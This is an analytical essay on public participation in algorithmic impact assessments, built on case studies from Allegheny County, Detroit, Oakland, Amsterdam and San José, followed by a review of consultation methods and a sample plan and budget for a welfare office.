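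How much say people have depends on what they are asked about. Suppose a welfare office asks claimants to comment on the wording of its letters, and their suggestions make the letters clearer. Nobody asks how long an investigator may hold up a payment, so the assessment doesn't cover claimants who can't pay their rent while they wait. It does record that the office consulted claimants, and a councillor who reads this may think they approved of the software. The office can also cite the consultation to anyone who objects later. Most of the 80 projects in the 2023 review carry this risk, because they asked people about one part of a system after somebody else had settled its purpose.

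Delgado and colleagues therefore reject the idea that some participation is always better than none. It can waste people's time, strengthen those who already dominate a community, or replace more serious participation. They ask teams to state in advance how much influence people will have, and over what, but don't demand full control for participants in every project. A welfare office could do this in its invitation by listing the decisions that are still open and those it has already made. Claimants could then judge whether the meeting was worth attending, and a councillor would know that claimants' views on the letters were not a judgment of the software.

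## Whether taking part changes the decision

An organisation can listen to the people affected and still make the same decision it would have made without them. To show that participation changed a decision, we have to know what the organisation planned beforehand, what it did afterwards and whether anything else explains the difference. If a welfare office drops its fraud-detection software a month after claimants object, it may have done so because of the objection or because the software failed its tests.

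Five public systems can be compared in this way. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) read 22 documents about three of them: the child-welfare score in Allegheny County, police facial recognition in Detroit, and the rules for buying surveillance technology in Oakland. Journalists and people involved in the projects have described the other two, Amsterdam's welfare fraud software and San José's street cameras.

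### Six meetings in Allegheny County

Allegheny County asked for proposals for its software in 2014 and began using it to score families in August 2016. In a later FAQ, the county wrote that community engagement had been a priority throughout and that it had held six meetings about the project, three of them early on. An evaluation the county published in 2018 lists the groups it had involved: its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document showing that the families themselves took part. The families appear in the documents only as people whose data the county uses, so "community" in practice meant mainly the professionals who work with them.

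At the meetings, people discussed whether the software would collect new data about families, and the presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. Pandey and Saxena contrast this discussion with an objection from affected families, reported in 2019 research, that such scores treat poverty as a sign that a child is in danger. They found no evidence in the county's documents that anyone had considered this objection, even to reject it. The county's ethics reviewers thought it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate predictor available. That reasoning helps a county choose between two predictors, but a more accurate score doesn't address a family's objection to being scored for its poverty.

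Some of the advocacy groups may have spoken for parents. But the caseworkers had a second way to influence results, because they decide what to do with a score, and families had no comparable way to correct those results. According to a study that Pandey and Saxena cite, the software alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the reports selected for investigation, and the workers' judgement reduced it to 9%.

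### Outvoted in Detroit

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. The council voted to extend the contract on 29 September 2020, after a coalition of civil rights organisations had opposed the technology at several hearings. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that people wanted "any and all tools" that might bring about justice.

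Pandey and Saxena point out that Petty was talking about Black residents under surveillance, while Tate was talking about victims of crime. In their reading, Tate turned a claim about racial injustice into a preference about public safety, which the council could outweigh with another. Tate didn't answer Petty's point, but a councillor can understand a demand and still reject it. The survey of residents two years later gives Tate's view some support, since most respondents expected more cameras to make them feel safer, though they were less enthusiastic about facial recognition.

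In 2021 the council passed an ordinance in response to the coalition's years of campaigning. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police use any new surveillance technology. The police can avoid these requirements in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves, and the council can approve the technology in closed session. Petty predicted that the police would use the exception repeatedly.

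The organiser also described herself as "beyond exhausted". Drawing on the philosopher Kelly Oliver, Pandey and Saxena argue that appealing to a government again and again without a real answer is a harm in itself, because it wears down people's capacity to act politically. One organiser's exhaustion is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it is still a reason for assessors to consider the burden of consultation, since calling the same people to a fourth meeting uses up their time and patience.

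### What the record leaves out

Pandey and Saxena think organisations keep failing to act on participation partly because of how they record it. They call this the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's argument that states simplify society into standard categories to administer it. The trap has three conditions: an agency can account only for what it has recorded, it chooses the categories for its records before it meets anyone, and the most threatening things people might say, such as a demand not to use the system at all, do not fit those categories.

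Suppose a welfare office meets 30 claimants. Twelve say the letters are confusing, eight want faster appeals, and ten say the city should not buy the software. The official's report form has one column for concerns and another for the design changes that address them. The first two complaints fit the form, but no design change addresses the third, so the official writes "concerns about trust" and proposes a leaflet. A councillor who reads the form will think the office has dealt with everything and won't learn that a third of the claimants opposed the purchase.

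If the failure happens this way, kinder facilitators and more detailed minutes won't prevent it, because the form was wrong before the meeting began. Pandey and Saxena expect that more detailed records would still filter out the same demands.

To test the idea, two researchers each coded all 22 documents for whether affected people appear in their own words, how officials describe their contributions, how officials justify decisions, where in the document the public's views appear, and which claims were missing. The researchers settled their differences by discussion but did not calculate how often they had agreed. Many of their disagreements concerned which claims were missing, the category that matters most for the argument.

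Their rule was to mark a claim as missing only if a community document, public testimony or campaign record in their collection showed that somebody had made it. They write that they included one community document for each case, but all eight Allegheny documents they list come from the county or from people it commissioned. The evidence for the families' objection comes from a separate study. For Detroit, their main document about the council vote is a report by the public radio station WDET, not the council's minutes. The report quotes Petty's opposition, so it can't show that an official record filtered it out.

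Both cases also have simpler explanations. In Allegheny the families were not at the meetings, so there may have been no dissent to leave out of a form. In Detroit the council heard the dissent and voted against it. A box marked "do not use this system" would help people whose demand is left out of a report, but not families who were never invited or campaigners whose demand the council has already rejected.

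### Oakland's commission

Oakland went further than the other two and put participation into law. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port, the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. Under a later ordinance, the council must consider the commission's recommendation before approving new surveillance technology. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights will be protected.

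Pandey and Saxena see this as a partial escape from the trap. They attribute it to four conditions: the law makes refusal possible before any particular consultation, the commission is independent of the police, the city has to justify the purchase, and the police must report every year. Campaigners won all four by organising outside the institutions they wanted to control, as the Scandinavian unions had done.

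The commission only advises, however, and the council can consider its advice and then ignore it. In 2021 a lawsuit by the group Secure Justice alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had not given the commission documents it had asked for. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to pursue the documents. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the problem is now whether the city obeys its own law, rather than whether it acknowledges objections.

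This makes their theory hard to test, because they can count any success as an escape from the trap and any failure as the trap in a new place. They do say they would be proved wrong by a public AI system in use over which good co-design gave a community real accountability without any outside legal authority. But this test, like the review by Delgado and colleagues, leaves out systems that people persuaded an agency not to use, which may be the clearest successes of participation.

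Oakland is therefore evidence against a strong version of the claim, that official procedures can never make room for refusal. It is weaker evidence that the four conditions work, because Pandey and Saxena rely mostly on the ordinance's wording and describe no purchase that the commission stopped or changed. They also mention that Oakland's law has an exception for exigent circumstances, so it differs less from Detroit's than their comparison suggests. The four conditions were introduced together in one city, so nobody can tell from this case which of them is necessary.

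### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers already sent suspicious applications to investigators, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped software would flag fewer people and choose them more accurately. It built a model that used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports what three news organisations found after obtaining several versions of the model and data from its use.

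The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of whom approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a standing body that advised the city on welfare and consisted of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives. Staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, two years after the work began, and met with it twice more.

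In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that using variables such as year of birth to predict fraud was discriminatory, that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate. In its letter, the council noted that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

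The developers removed age and some other variables and carried on. The project manager, Paul de Koning, later said the whole council would never have supported the idea because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalled that "everyone was against it."

The city then measured who was likely to be flagged without good reason, and the answer kept changing:

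| Who did the flagging | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the software | Dutch nationals and women |
| The first model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch applicants and men |
| The adjusted model, before the pilot | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch applicants |
| The adjusted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. To correct this, the developers gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants who had made serious errors and more weight to Western ones. This removed the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in testing, but in the pilot the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants. The journalists also found that it was more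 likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked for bias.

During the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed checking. But according to the account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, the journalists' account is probably more reliable because they analysed the model themselves and had no project to defend.

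The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 45 of the men and 55 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. It would be true to say, as an official might, that this result is inconclusive, and also to report, as a journalist might, that the model wrongly flagged more women.

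In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights specialist whom the city had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. He had already warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024.

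Bias explains the timing of this decision much better than the Participation Council's advice. The city had that advice for a year before it launched the pilot, and it stopped only after seeing the pilot's results. It also didn't need the council to tell it to test for bias, since the 2021 presentation had already covered a bias analysis. The city would probably have found the same problem and stopped even if the council had never met, and it would probably have continued despite the council if the pilot had gone well. De Koning said of the adjusted model, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

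The council may still have influenced how officials reacted to the bias. Groot Wassink told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for defending a pilot that showed enormous bias. The childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the national government in 2021, probably made him more cautious than one advisory letter did. De Zwart's recommendation also came in the same month as the decision. But the council did change the model, because developers removed variables that its members had identified. openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation "crucial" to the development phase, which is a fair description of that change but overstates the council's role in ending the pilot.

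The city gave a technical answer to the objection about discrimination but apparently none to the claim that the whole scheme was disproportionate. Even a perfectly fair model would have processed everyone's data to find a few fraudsters. Pandey and Saxena's theory predicts this difference, and one public record in Amsterdam fits it. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms, covers several assessments of the model and the expected benefits, but not the Participation Council's advice. The version last changed in September 2025, two years after the pilot, still describes the model as better than staff at judging applications. However, the city published the demand to stop on its own research platform, so an official record can preserve such a demand, although the city went ahead anyway.

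Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though it had measured bias in their decisions. Van der Vliet said her group had always known the old process was discriminatory. She and other advocates had wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. The Participation Council has not existed since 2024.

### San José's cameras

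In July 2023 San José's city council told staff to test whether cameras could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. That December a city car began filming the streets of one district. Four companies used software to search the footage for potholes, rubbish and vehicles with people living in them, and the city also planned to detect tents. Mayor Matt Mahan said officials needed to know where the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them", according to Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* The city's chief information officer said the aim was to send outreach teams.

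*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a city whose privacy office was working with Data & Society on an algorithmic impact assessment that would let local organisations comment before the city adopted the software. Many residents feared that the city would use the software to punish people living in tents and vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They wanted officials to state its purpose, and asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waits for shelter.

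Their fear was reasonable, because the City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* allowed the police to ask for stored footage, although they could not use the cameras for active monitoring.

However, most of the residents who raised concerns worked for immigrant rights, and the city had approached organisations that represent homeless people. As Young and Kneese describe the assessment, few if any participants were speaking about their own tent or vehicle. A reporter did interview one such resident, Tami Rule, 56, who had moved into a motorhome with her husband after a fire destroyed their apartment. Her biggest worry was that strangers would gawk at footage of the clothes, shoes and potted plants they kept outside, though she said she wouldn't mind if the footage helped somebody understand what living in a camper was like. One person can't represent thousands, but her worry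 differs from the fear of towing that an advocate expressed in the same article, and an assessor who spoke only to organisations could easily miss her concern.

While the assessment was under way, the *Guardian* reported on the cameras on its front page, and the public reaction was fierce. The city then shifted its focus from detecting tents and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. Young and Kneese credit the newspaper more than the assessment for this change. Their judgement is convincing because they work for the organisation that helped run the assessment, and so had an interest in crediting the assessment.

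But the newspaper may not have been the only cause either. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises the city's own report, gives "capacity limitations and privacy concerns" as the reasons for dropping tents. It adds that the software was only 12.5% accurate at detecting lived-in vehicles, compared with 97% for potholes. A city would have good reason to give up on such a poor detector even if nobody had complained. These causes all favoured the same decision, so we can't tell from the outcome how much each contributed.

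The change was also less complete than it first appears. The City of San José's September 2025 press release, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the cameras could detect. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* mentions potholes, dumped rubbish and debris in the second phase, but not tents or vehicles.

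The city held two webinars for that phase in February 2025, aimed at groups such as cycling clubs. Arias, who works for a non-profit organisation that advised the city, writes that residents' feedback led the team to concentrate more on bike lanes and to blur faces. It is plausible that feedback increased the focus on bike lanes, although a webinar for cyclists was always likely to have that result. But the city had already promised to blur faces in its rules for the first phase, so comparing only the feedback with the final design would wrongly credit participation with that decision.

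The outcome residents feared in the assessment happened even without the software. According to the Office of Mayor Matt Mahan's *San José to Launch Pilot Program Addressing Oversized and Lived-in Vehicles* (2024), city staff spent two months counting oversized and lived-in vehicles by hand and found just over 900. The city used the count to plan 30 temporary and up to 10 permanent tow-away zones, where it could tow and impound any vehicle that stayed. It established the first zone in January 2025. It also planned a second secure parking site, but with room for at most 85 vehicles.

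An assessment of the cameras could influence how the city found people, but not what it did after finding them. It makes little difference to someone living in a motorhome whether a camera or a clerk records where it is parked. Residents had tried to raise the larger question of what the city would do next by asking about enforcement and rents.

### Timing, legal force and outside pressure

The cases differ in when people had a chance to speak, whether the law gave their words any force, and whether anyone outside the process pressed the organisation to act:

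| Case | When people could speak | Legal force | Outside pressure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Before launch, but the record shows no families | None | Published criticism | No change traced to the meetings |
| Detroit | Three years after the contract | None until 2021 | A long campaign | The council extended the contract, then passed an ordinance |
| Oakland | Before each purchase | The council must consider advice | A campaign, then a lawsuit | The procedure for buying technology |
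| Amsterdam | Two years into development | None | Fear of another scandal | Some variables, and later the whole project, mainly because of bias |
| San José | During the pilot | None | A newspaper report | The system's scope, but not the towing |

People who speak early can influence more of a system. Amsterdam's Participation Council could get a variable removed because the developers had not finished the model, while Detroit's campaigners faced a system the police had already used for three years. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) recommends asking for public input while a project is still an idea. Even Amsterdam asked too late by this standard, because its staff had already worked on Smart Check for two years. Accepting the council's advice meant writing off that work. The city eventually put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. But early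 consultation doesn't help people who aren't invited, as the first three meetings in Allegheny County show.

A legal duty gives people something to enforce when an organisation does not cooperate. Oakland's ordinance did not prevent the dispute over the commission's documents, but it gave Secure Justice grounds to sue, whereas Amsterdam's Participation Council could only write a letter. The lawsuit is evidence that a legal duty can fail and is still worth having. It is not evidence that a commission needs a veto, because no city in this group gave its residents one.

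Outside pressure preceded every major change in the table, including the two ordinances. Young and Kneese suggest that assessors brief journalists, publish early findings and report directly to senior officials, but they admit that working with the press can conflict with the cooperation an assessor needs from the organisation. *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, Data & Society's summary of its first three trials, similarly reports that assessments have influence when news media or policy requirements back them. The San José assessment was one of those trials, so this is not independent support.

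Pressure is also not enough on its own. Detroit's coalition could not stop the contract, and Allegheny County was still defending its score in 2024, years after Virginia Eubanks criticised it. Pressure also does not always favour the people most exposed to harm. In San José, high school pupils campaigned for a ban on motorhomes near schools after what they described as break-ins and discarded needles, and many other residents wanted tougher enforcement. The city responded to them too. These residents could put pressure on the council all year round, whereas people living in vehicles depended on a British newspaper taking an interest.

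These cases also suggest that organisations don't ignore all non-binding advice. Amsterdam accepted advice about how to build its model but rejected advice not to build it. In an impact assessment, then, people with no power over the purchase can still get a harm recognised and reduced. But if the harm comes from the system's purpose, and removing a variable won't reduce it, they probably need a legal right or a powerful ally as well as consultation.

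### Why five cases cannot give a success rate

How many of the five consultations worked depends on the definition of success. In four of them, the organisation changed something after people spoke or campaigned, but no organisation abandoned a system mainly because the people it had consulted objected.

The cases also drew attention for reasons connected with their outcomes. Pandey and Saxena chose theirs because they differed in informative ways, not because they were typical. Journalists investigated Amsterdam because an unusually careful project had failed, and San José became well known because of a public outcry. A city that dropped a bad idea after its first meeting with residents, or one that held a meeting, changed nothing and heard no more about it, would have produced no outcry and perhaps no documents. Nobody knows how many cities of either kind there are.

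Even a random sample of five cases would be too small to estimate how often taking part changes the decision. If it did so in two of the five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. For a proper estimate, researchers would have to draw a large random sample from a list of systems that agencies had considered, including those they abandoned, and compare each agency's plans before and after it consulted anyone. The Dutch register is a possible starting point because it keeps entries for systems no longer in use, but researchers would also need the letters and minutes behind each entry. The register does not record, for example, that anyone had advised Amsterdam to stop.

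## Methods for bringing absent groups into an assessment

Allegheny County held six meetings about its child-welfare score, and its documents don't show that any of the scored families came. People can be absent from an assessment because the organisers don't know about them, nobody has explained the system to them, or they can't get to the meeting. Those who do come may get no answer or have no way to refuse the system. Most methods remove only one or two of these obstacles.

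The most practical set of instructions is a toolkit that Data & Society published in May 2026 with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. It was developed through 18 months of trials at Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) for offices without large technical teams. Staff choose which groups to approach, introduce them to AI, discuss the system with them, analyse what they say and publish a report.

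### Finding people

Staff begin with one system. Data & Society's *Outreach Plan* recommends thorough engagement for any system that could affect whether people get or keep housing, work or health care. It does not list welfare payments, though a family that loses its benefit may soon lose its home. Staff then list the groups that have little part in the organisation's decisions about technology, and look for evidence that the same kind of technology has failed particular people elsewhere. They add groups that matter locally, such as Deaf students in a town with a Deaf university, and choose at least three of the groups.

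A welfare office that searched for problems with risk scores would probably find the case of Rotterdam's young single mothers, and could invite young single mothers among its own clients to join the assessment before it bought a system. But a search can only find problems that somebody has already reported, so it would not help a group like the Dutch tenants of flat 4A.

The next step is to find organisations that represent the chosen groups. The ideal partner has direct contact with the people it serves, full-time staff and an interest in policy. Volunteer groups can also help, but these criteria favour established charities, so the office will mainly meet people those charities know. Staff could at least use Benjamin's maps, with their marked blanks, to keep track of who is still missing. A welfare office also has its own record of past investigations, which no charity has. It could write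 to a random sample of the people whom investigators checked and cleared, some of whom have never been to an advice centre.

An earlier version of the guide, Data & Society's *Start Here*, justifies starting with vulnerable groups by comparing this to dropped kerbs, which help parents with pushchairs as well as wheelchair users. The comparison works for a clearer letter, which helps every claimant. It works less well where interests conflict, as they did between San José's motorhome residents and the neighbours who wanted the motorhomes towed. The case for asking the people most at risk doesn't depend on everyone else benefiting.

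### Explaining the system

The introduction to AI is a 90-minute lecture with interactive parts, although Data & Society also offers a 45-minute session built around ChatGPT. The materials are in English and Spanish. A second session deals with the system itself. Data & Society's *Session 2 Run of Show* gives this sample timetable, for software that detects objects in a city's streets:

| Part of the session | Minutes |
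|---|---|
| Welcome and introductions | About 15 |
| City staff explain the problem, the technology and its purpose | 5–7 |
| First reactions and questions | 10 |
| Hopes | 15 |
| Concerns | 15 |
| Expectations | 15 |
| Closing | 5 |

Under "expectations", the facilitator asks how the city should use the data, who should have access to it, how long the city should keep it and what protections the community needs. These questions are sensible for a camera but mostly wrong for a welfare office, where a claimant may care more about how long the office withholds her payment than how long it keeps her data. The office should replace at least one of them with "What should happen to your payment while we check it?" It should also ask directly whether to buy the software, because the timetable sets aside no time for that question.

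People may not need the first session. Data & Society concluded from its first three pilots that participants did not need technical expertise in AI to challenge a system's premise or foresee its consequences. The Robodebt claimants, who needed to know only what they had earned in May, support this. The pilots are weaker evidence because one group included AI researchers and students, and another consisted mostly of media studies students. The objections people made are a better guide, and few of them required any knowledge of how a model works.

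### Two chatbots

Between November 2023 and February 2024, AIMLab and the Mozilla Foundation assessed Zuzi, a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa. A non-profit then called Kwanele had built it on a version of GPT-4, mainly to explain how to get legal help and protection orders when no staff were free. According to Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025), 27 people took part in two two-hour workshops. In the first, they invented a character called T, who turns to the chatbot after an assault, and discussed what she might ask and what could go wrong. Using a fictional character let them draw on experience without having to tell their own story. In the second, they tried the chatbot with personas and questions of their own.

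In four hours, participants identified many problems. An abuser might check his partner's phone or notice the partner using it more. The chatbot, Zuzi, told people not to share personal details and then asked for their location. Participants found its advice to talk to someone they trusted condescending, since many survivors have nobody like that or depend on the abuser for money. One person felt its probing questions resembled a police interrogation. Some doubted that AI was the right tool. Others liked getting help without facing a counsellor, and one compared Zuzi to "an older sister with legal knowledge".

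Only six of the 27 participants attended as survivors, compared with seven AI researchers and students and eight social workers and service providers. Kwanele had invited people from its own community, and both workshops were in English. The organisers did not consult rural survivors outside Kwanele's network or children, although many of the scenarios involved a child in crisis. Working through a trusted organisation helped them find survivors, but only those the organisation could already reach.

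The third pilot concerned Zenith, a chatbot that offers tarot readings, astrology and relationship advice. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) describes online workshops in which 28 undergraduates at a private university in San Francisco tried to find the chatbot's weaknesses. They worried that users would depend on it instead of friends, that the company might sell what users confided, and that it would respond badly to someone talking about self-harm. They also said they were often more comfortable telling private things to the chatbot than to a stranger, which makes the worry about data more serious.

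The students resembled the customers the company wanted. Nobody consulted the psychics who already worked through its other platforms and might lose work to Zenith, although the company could have reached them with one email. Affected people can therefore be left out of an assessment even when they are easy to find.

### Making it possible to attend

For each partner organisation, the toolkit lists what an office needs to hold sessions in person:

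- two 90-minute sessions, with wide publicity beforehand
- a public room that disabled people can use, with a screen
- trained interpreters
- gift cards for participants and a fee for the organisation
- snacks, and childcare for parents
- someone to answer questions afterwards
- enough time to prepare all this

Most of these items are cheap, and leaving one out can exclude a whole group. A single mother may need the childcare more than the gift card. A welfare office must make sure that a gift card doesn't count as income and reduce somebody's benefit. If people are afraid of the office, it should ignore the advice to record the session and instead let an outsider take notes without names.

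Including absent groups takes time and money, which assessment teams may lack. *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (Data & Society, 2024) reports that almost all the lab's pilots took far longer than expected. One product changed dramatically 20 minutes before the first workshop, and some of the staff the lab worked with lost their jobs. The team behind a Seattle toolkit for campaigners paid its reviewers and tested its documents with screen readers for blind users, but could not find funding to translate them.

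### Getting an answer

After the sessions, staff using the AIMLab toolkit pick out the main questions, concerns and experiences. The sample timetable includes a third and final session in which staff take this analysis back to each group for comment. The list of resources allows for only two sessions per organisation, so an office that budgets from it could easily drop the third. Data & Society recommends publishing the report and sharing it with participants, but nothing obliges the office to act on it.

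In the pilots, Kwanele promised modest changes, such as updated definitions of abuse, and explored ways for users to give feedback within the chatbot, but made no formal changes during the assessment. It mostly wanted comments that would improve the model's performance. The chatbot, Zuzi, is now part of an app called Grit, according to the BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy*, so doubts about using a chatbot at all did not stop the project. Zenith's owner treated the workshops as user testing and planned to let users unlock new personas to keep them coming back. The product manager found the written findings "empowering as leverage in internal discussions", which is a benefit, though a small one for the users.

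An older British design gave participants a better chance of getting an answer. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote its *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of health-service scans. Researchers and companies applying for the scans would first describe their project's possible harms. A paid panel of 8 to 12 patients and members of the public would then hold a three-hour workshop. The applicants would present the project and answer questions for 20 minutes, then mostly listen while the panel discussed its possible effects with help from an independent expert. The applicants would then revise their assessment, and a committee would decide whether to give them the data.

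The best feature of this design is a separate note-taker. The panel would check the notes, which would go to the committee alongside the developers' own account, so the developers could not leave out a criticism unnoticed. The developers would also have a strong reason to respond, because the committee could refuse them the scans. One weakness is that only successful applicants had to publish their assessments, and the public might learn more from those of rejected applicants. The design is a good idea, but there is little public evidence that it works. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI* mentions a trial and states that the wider programme is over, but gives no results.

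Civil society groups want something similar for the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out five phases and says the assessment must inform the decision to deploy a system, not justify it afterwards. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wants engagement throughout the process. The Spanish consumer group CECU (2025) asks organisations to document how participation influenced the outcome, which would show whether an organisation had consulted people without changing anything.

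CECU compared existing models for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) and found that the Catalan data protection authority's model has no specific guidance on public participation. It found that the Dutch model encourages reflection but needs a facilitator to keep that reflection from becoming superficial. These models have not yet been tested under the legal duty to carry out a FRIA, because that duty has not begun to apply.

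*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a more technical way to keep track of answers, in which an organisation would keep a ledger linking each contribution to the change it led to, and each change to a test that anyone can repeat. Suppose a claimant reports that the software flags her whenever her hours vary. The office changes the model and saves 50 applications with irregular pay as a test. If a later update flags them again, the ledger shows that the office has broken its promise. A community representative could then use a "capability voucher" to ask for a pause. The claimant could earn credits because her test caught the fault, and the office might convert them into money.

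Mushkani reviewed the documents of four urban AI projects to see how much of this information they already recorded. Only one reported how it paid participants, and none fully linked contributions to changes. He has also checked that software can validate example entries, but no public agency has used the ledger. A ledger would record only what an organisation claims to have changed and why. For example, San José could have entered its blurring of faces as a response to residents, even though it had promised the blurring before the webinars. Mushkani also warns that a ledger could expose participants to surveillance or encourage organisations to fill in fields without giving up any power. The office would have to record frightened claimants' contributions without identifying them.

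### Being able to refuse

People who are not invited to take part in an assessment can still object from outside. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits* describes the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which Krafft, Young and colleagues developed in Seattle with civil rights groups in 2019 and 2020. It contains a definition of AI for policy debates, a flowchart for deciding whether a technology fits that definition, a worksheet for breaking a system into parts, and a list of questions for officials and vendors, such as whether operators learn how accurate the system is. A campaigner can take the list to a council meeting without waiting for the city to organise a workshop.

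Three paid panels reviewed drafts of the toolkit, one made up of racial and social justice activists, one of immigrants' rights activists, and one of activists for formerly incarcerated people. They asked for a shorter, clearer version that focused more on harm. The reviews tested whether campaigners found the toolkit useful, but not whether it ever changed a city's decision. The toolkit also relied on favourable local conditions. Seattle's 2017 ordinance required the city to list its surveillance technologies, report on each one and put them before the council, which gave campaigners information to question and a council that could say no.

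Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to refuse. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), states should consult them through their own institutions to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. Consultation that begins after a contract is signed does not meet this standard, because consent must be sought beforehand. The declaration is not a binding treaty, and governments and lawyers disagree about whether the consent requirement amounts to a veto.

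Indigenous organisations have also drawn up rules for data. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. Under both, a people governs data about itself collectively, so one member's consent is not enough. The Havasupai case in Arizona shows why this matters. Members of the tribe gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research, but university researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples.

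Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has put this kind of control into practice with AI. It collected recordings of spoken Māori from its community, used them to build speech recognition, and licenses the data on terms meant to benefit Māori. Government commitments are weaker. Agencies that signed New Zealand's Algorithm Charter promise to include a Māori perspective in their algorithms, which is not the same as obtaining Māori consent. The *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* on data.govt.nz supports an assessment process made up of a questionnaire and a report.

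These rights can't simply be extended to benefit claimants, because they depend on a people's right to govern itself and on institutions that can give or withhold consent. Claimants have no such institutions, and many would rather not be a group. A welfare office could still ask claimants at the same stage, and ask again before using old records for a new purpose.

The evidence for these methods is uneven:

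| Method | What people have tried | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| AIMLab toolkit | Three pilots during its development | Whether offices will act on what they hear |
| Ada Lovelace Institute's healthcare assessment | A trial, with no results on NHS England's page | Whether panels change decisions about data |
| Algorithmic Equity Toolkit | Review by three panels of activists | Whether it changes what cities buy |
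| ECNL's FRIA guide | Published guidance | How it works once the duty applies |
| Participation ledger | Software checks on example entries | Use by a public agency |
| Indigenous data rules | Control of some data by communities themselves | Whether agencies' assessments will honour a refusal |

### A plan for the welfare office

A city considering fraud software could combine parts of these methods. It would start before choosing a supplier, while it could still decide to hire more staff instead. It would invite four groups of ten people: single parents, people with irregular work, people who need an interpreter, and people whom investigators checked and cleared in the past year. A charity, a union and a migrants' organisation could recruit the first three groups. An advice centre could handle replies from the fourth, so that the fraud team never saw who had answered. If about 9% responded,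 as in the Detroit survey, the city would need to write to a little over 100 cleared people to recruit ten.

Each group would meet three times for 90 minutes. At the first meeting, staff would explain the software using one correct flag and one mistake as worked examples. The second would cover participants' hopes and concerns, and whether to buy the software. At the third, the office would bring its written answers. An interviewer from outside the office would also hold anonymous interviews with 15 people too frightened to join a group. Simulated claimants would be cheaper, but they would be least reliable in the cases the office knows least about.

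With invented but plausible prices, the budget might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Payments to 40 participants, at €50 a session | €6,000 |
| Fees for four partner organisations | €6,000 |
| Independent facilitator and note-taker, 12 sessions | €8,400 |
| Interpreters, six sessions | €1,800 |
| Childcare, 12 sessions | €1,800 |
| Rooms and food | €2,400 |
| Fifteen anonymous interviews | €3,000 |
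| Translation | €2,000 |
| Analysis and public report | €5,000 |
| **Total** | **€36,400** |

This figure excludes the office's own staff time. It is about what Amsterdam paid Deloitte, and about 7% of what the city spent on Smart Check before abandoning it.

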